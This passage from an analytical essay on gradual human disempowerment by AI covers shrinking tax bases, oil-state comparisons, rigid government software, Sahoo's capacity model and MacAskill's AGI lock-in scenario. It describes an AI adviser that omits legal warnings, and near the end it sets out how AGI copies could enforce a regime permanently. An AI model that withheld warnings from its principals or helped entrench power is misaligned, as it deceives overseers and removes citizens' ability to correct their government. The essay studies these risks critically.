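Labour's share in the United States has long been about 60 per cent. If *ε* is 1, a value chosen only for illustration, the maximum is 37.5 per cent of national income. If labour's share fell to 20 per cent, the maximum would fall to about 17 per cent, and the government would have to find more than half of the original 37.5 per cent elsewhere.

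Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people live comfortably but have little say in what the state does, from a worse one, in which the state stops protecting even their basic needs. They also expect the losses to spread, since a company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying for rules that suit it. Government support for everyone who has lost a wage could also backfire, because people would then depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

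### The comparison with oil states

The closest existing example is the *rentier state*, which is funded largely by income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such governments can act more independently of their citizens, who take less part in politics when nobody taxes them. The rulers can also use the money to keep the army and powerful families loyal.

The citizens do not necessarily end up poor. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent a lot of oil money on public jobs and subsidies. Saudis and Omanis cannot vote out their rulers, though, so these countries are closer to the milder outcome than to the worse one.

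Oil also doesn't determine a country's politics by itself. Saudi Arabia was a monarchy before anyone found oil there, while Norway was already a democracy and has remained one. A democracy that came to depend on AI revenue would start with parties, courts and newspapers, as Norway did. But Norway still taxes its people heavily and needs them to work, so its example is only partly reassuring.

The comparison with oil states may understate the risk, because oil money can replace taxes but not the people who guard prisons and process claims. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services. AI could eventually do that work too, and no state in history has managed without people.

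Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on the use of AI models, paid at the point of sale, and want governments to introduce it before they lose the incentive to do so. The surcharge would replace some of the lost revenue, but it could also make the state dependent on AI revenue, much as some states depend on oil revenue. Because their version would tax only final customers, it would give governments some reason to care whether people can still afford to buy anything.

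### Where automated rules fit in

Frozen rules weaken the first kind of influence, deliberate control. Dutch voters can elect a parliament that wants to tax actual investment returns, and parliament can pass the law, but taxpayers' bills change only when the tax office has programmers available. The second kind of influence was intact in that case. The Dutch government wanted the reform and was losing money while it waited. The delay is therefore evidence that software can hold up what people voted for, but not that the government had stopped caring what they wanted.

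Governments also lose staff who understand their rules. The Dutch tax office is running out of Cool:Gen specialists, and Michigan's auditor found that the state could not maintain its eligibility system without Deloitte. An AI agent could explain an old program to a new employee in an afternoon. But if nobody in the agency knows the rules independently, nobody can tell when the explanation is wrong, and the agency depends on the AI as Michigan depended on Deloitte.

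Automation also removes officials who might refuse an order or report a mistake. Kulveit and colleagues think this discretion helps tie a state to its people, because officials interpret even rigid laws with some judgement. Robodebt is a mixed example, because a compliance officer noticed the fault and reported it, but her superiors did nothing.

| Step in the argument | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
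| Software delays or alters changes that politicians want | Strong in the Dutch tax case and in the American benefit increase of March 2020 |
| Agencies lose people who understand the rules | Good, but mostly because of retirement and outsourcing |
| Fewer staff means fewer warnings | Some, from Robodebt, where managers also ignored warnings they received |
| A few people redirect many decisions by reconfiguring software | One clear case, the US immigration detention tool |
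| Governments serve people less when they need them less | Historical comparisons that have other possible explanations |
| AI replaces enough workers, soldiers and officials to have this effect | Conjecture |
| Losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce each other | Conjecture, with partial precedents such as the tobacco industry's influence on policy and public attitudes |
| The loss becomes permanent | Conjecture |

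The first four steps, which are better supported, are ordinary administrative failures of a kind governments have often recovered from. They make the last four somewhat easier to imagine, but someone can accept the first four and reject the rest without contradiction.

### Protection, stronger parliaments and delay

Frozen rules can protect people from a government that wants to take something away. The older British benefit systems could not safely have dropped a higher rate mid-year, and Medicaid recipients in some American states have gained six months because the systems were not ready. But this protection is crude, because a government that cannot easily adjust a benefit can still close it to new claimants, as Britain did with its older benefits in 2018 while the old software kept running. Rigid software therefore protects existing recipients from a partial cut better than it protects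 a benefit from abolition.

If AI makes reform easier, elected bodies could gain power. Structural changes to Dutch income tax sometimes have to wait longer than a parliamentary term. If AI cut the wait to a year, a coalition could carry out its programme and let voters judge the results. This would strengthen deliberate control, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to decline. It would work only if elected members could also check what the programmers had done. San Francisco's supervisors found it hard to check a 362-page ordinance.

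A delay is also different from a permanent loss of control. The Dutch parliament is still deciding how to tax investments, and it can change its mind again. Robodebt lasted more than four years and did terrible damage, but courts, journalists and a royal commission eventually exposed it, and the government is paying compensation.

### Would everyone lose power, or everyone except a few?

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, largely accepts the argument about the state but draws a different conclusion. Once governments no longer need their citizens' labour, power could pass to a small group of officials, executives and owners of capital. Davidson does not see why that group would lose power too, provided its AI systems do what they are told. Its members could ask a truthful AI adviser whether they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to agree on a response.

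He argues similarly that if people stop earning wages, the income goes to whoever owns the machines, and the owners are human. Even if AI systems somehow earned their own money, he adds, governments could tax it. He estimates that all humans losing power despite well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims. He presents these as rough notes after a couple of days with the paper, so the factor of ten is a guess.

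Defenders of the thesis can reply that someone can lose real power while keeping it formally. Britain's tax office still collects money in the King's name, although no king has set a tax for centuries. But this history fits an open struggle for power at least as well as a gradual loss. Parliament's side fought a war against Charles I and executed him, and James II fled when his opponents invited a replacement.

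The Cabinet ministers who approved Robodebt had the formal power to stop it, but the proposal in front of them left out the legal warning. A truthful AI adviser would have told them about the warning, but one that the department had set up to support its own proposals might have left it out, as officials did. Davidson's reassurance therefore depends on whom the AI works for, as well as on whether it follows instructions.

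Davidson also objects to the assumption that handing decisions to AI must be bad, because people are often selfish or incompetent and a well-designed system might serve them better than they serve each other. This is a fair point about the quality of decisions, since a claimant would probably prefer a correct decision from an AI agent to a wrong one from a tired clerk. But a good decision under current policy gives the claimant no influence over future policy.

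If Davidson is right that the main risk is power in the hands of a few, rules that are easy to redirect are more dangerous than rigid ones. Old software obstructs anyone who wants to change the rules, including a would-be autocrat, while an AI agent's prompt gives an advantage to whoever can edit it. Suppose an agency's AI agent decides 5,000 claims a day and a minister gives it an unlawful instruction. If a court needs 80 working days to stop the instruction, the agent will have applied it to 400,000 claims by then, and the minister may have had time to use the same method elsewhere.

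However, there is much better evidence for rigidity, which has already cost many people money in several countries. Redirecting a whole benefit system by prompt is still only a possibility. Both problems can also occur together. An agency could let a minister change the agent's instructions in a minute while claimants spend years on appeals, and every wrong decision would stay in force until somebody challenged it. Making the software easier to change would not help those claimants unless parliament, the courts or the agency's own staff could also get it changed.

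### The policy myopia model

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes another explanation of how people would lose control in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can. In its scenario, information systems designed to capture attention push governments from one visible crisis to the next. The crises use up the money and experts that would have gone into preventing later ones. Because human judgement seems slow and costly, agencies delegate more decisions to AI, and their staff get worse at questioning it. Eventually nobody can correct the values that designers wrote into the AI systems years earlier.

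Sahoo turns this into a model. Write *C* for people's capacity to challenge the AI's decisions and *D* for the share of decisions that agencies delegate. Let *u* be 1 in a year when the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. With Sahoo's main estimates,

*C* next year = *C* this year × (1 − 0.08 × *D* − 0.09 × *u*).

If an agency delegates everything and never uses its human capacity, *C*, that capacity falls by 17 per cent a year, and about 16 per cent of it is left after ten years. If the agency delegates half of its decisions and keeps its staff practising, *C* still falls by 4 per cent a year. The equation has no term for hiring or training, so *C* can only fall or stay the same. In reality, the agency could hire and train people, and if that added 5 per cent a year, capacity would grow in the second case.

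The decline is thus an assumption of the model, not a result. Sahoo varies the two rates and finds a point of no return in every scenario, after 8 to 50 years. These scenarios don't test whether the decline is inevitable, because they all include losses but no recovery. One of the paper's charts shows capacity recovering under Sahoo's preferred reforms, but the equation cannot produce such a recovery.

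The paper's data are also weak. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and says the 2007 figure was 86 per cent of all federal spending. That implies a total of about $174 billion, but the government spent about $2.7 trillion that year. The percentage may refer to some smaller total, but as stated it is wrong. Sahoo's sources for how quickly unused skills fade include a study called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. Its title suggests the opposite, and remembering words for a few seconds has little to do with whether a ministry's staff still understand its pension rules.

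The paper is more useful as an argument. People lose skills they stop using, and an agency that has dismissed its caseworkers will find it hard to judge the system that replaced them. Sahoo also warns that a formal right to object can make delegation look acceptable even when objections change nothing. Something like this happened under Robodebt, when people won their own cases at the tribunal but the department kept averaging everyone else's income.

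The step from lost capacity to permanently fixed values is weaker. If the values are in a prompt or in readable code, someone can change them quickly with AI's help. People who can tell whether the change is an improvement would be scarce. For that reason alone, some of Sahoo's remedies make sense even without relying on the model. Governments would protect the budgets of institutions that plan ahead, and would reserve some important decisions for people even when AI is faster, so that officials stay in practice.

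### How quickly institutions change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on the technology. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor took a similar view earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies despite their enormous effects.

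If they are right, governments will replace their staff more slowly than AI's abilities would allow, and will have time to notice what is going wrong. Davidson argues similarly that a gradual problem gives people time to respond, and that they will understand it better once it has begun. Both views are reasons to doubt that the public will lose control before anyone can react.

Obstacles that slow change do not fully answer Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument already assumes gradual change. A slow loss of human influence can still become hard to reverse if the people who could reverse it leave in the meantime. An agency can dismiss 500 caseworkers in a few months, but training 500 new ones who understand the rules takes much longer. Some harmful changes also meet few obstacles. Robodebt started quickly, partly because officials skipped the slow step of asking parliament for a new law.

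Kapoor and colleagues regard institutions as a source of stability but think they need serious reform, and they criticise people who defend existing arrangements for their own sake. They don't treat slowness as good in itself, so in medicine they would also ask whether drug testing can become faster. For taxes and benefits, the same approach means finding out which delays let people check a change and which exist only because nobody has maintained the software. Parliament's vote on the Dutch investment tax causes the first kind of delay, and the shortage of Cool:Gen programmers causes the second.

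### From entrenchment to lock-in

Status-quo entrenchment makes change harder. *Lock-in* is a much stronger idea, which the philosopher William MacAskill discusses in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), using a definition from *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of society is locked in at a certain moment if its long-run future was uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes are likely afterwards. The feature can still change. For example, if a country's victory in a technological race largely determined who would govern the world for the next thousand years, that would count as lock-in even if the laws kept changing.

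MacAskill describes how a dominant government could use AGI to do this deliberately:

- It would train an AGI to understand a constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
- It would give this AGI authority over the country's police and military systems, or design those systems to obey the constitution.
- It would keep copies in several places, so that nobody could end the arrangement by destroying one of them.
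- As the working systems learned and changed, it would load the original copy to check that they still had the same goals.

Reloading the original AGI has no equivalent in existing law. American judges argue about what the framers of the Constitution meant, and MacAskill compares reloading the AGI to calling up the framers' ghosts and asking them.

A group might not need all this at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their power for only ten years, but use those years to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

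Whether it leads to permanent power depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. Suppose the leaders have a 90 per cent chance of surviving each stage. They have a 59 per cent chance of getting through the first five, which add up to 310 years, but if the risk stays constant they will almost certainly lose power eventually. If the risk instead halves at each stage, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, they have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. These figures are invented, but they show that even leaders who last a long time will almost certainly lose power eventually unless their risk keeps falling.

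Today's frozen rules are far from locked in. For that to happen, the system would have to resist amendment, not just make it slow and expensive. It would need control over enforcement, so that a new government could not switch it off. And the events that usually end old arrangements, such as lost elections, wars and new inventions, would have to lose their effect. Cool:Gen meets none of these conditions. Dutch officials want to get rid of it, parliament can order them to, and its supporters are not using it to stay in power.

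Legacy systems tend to need replacing eventually, because their programmers retire and their suppliers lose interest. If AI could maintain a program from 1988 indefinitely, an agency would never have to replace it and reconsider the rules inside it. People could still change those rules, so this would not yet be lock-in, but they would lose one of the occasions that now make them think about the rules. MacAskill similarly observes that death has always limited how long one ruler's values can last.

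MacAskill thinks lasting effects of this kind are fairly likely this century, though he does not think all of them would be bad. The US Constitution has helped preserve some liberal values for more than two centuries, and he suggests that AI-enforced institutions might preserve them for much longer. People who share those values may welcome that, but their descendants might find flaws in the rules and have no way to correct them.

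The economist Robin Hanson doubts that lock-in could last forever. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply to an earlier version of the argument, he argues that even a power ruling the whole Earth would probably face competition from aliens in about a billion years, though that would be too late to help the people living under it before then. He also objects to MacAskill's plan for preventing one set of values from taking over. MacAskill wanted institutions strong enough to hold back change for a while, and Hanson notes that this requires a central power able to stop change.

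The same difficulty applies to safeguards for AI in government. Sahoo's protected budgets are meant to be hard for politicians to cut, and a law that reserves certain decisions for humans would need similar protection from ministers who want to save money. That protection would also make a badly designed safeguard hard to repair. An expiry date would help, because parliament would have to vote to renew the safeguard after, say, ten years, while no minister could remove it before then.
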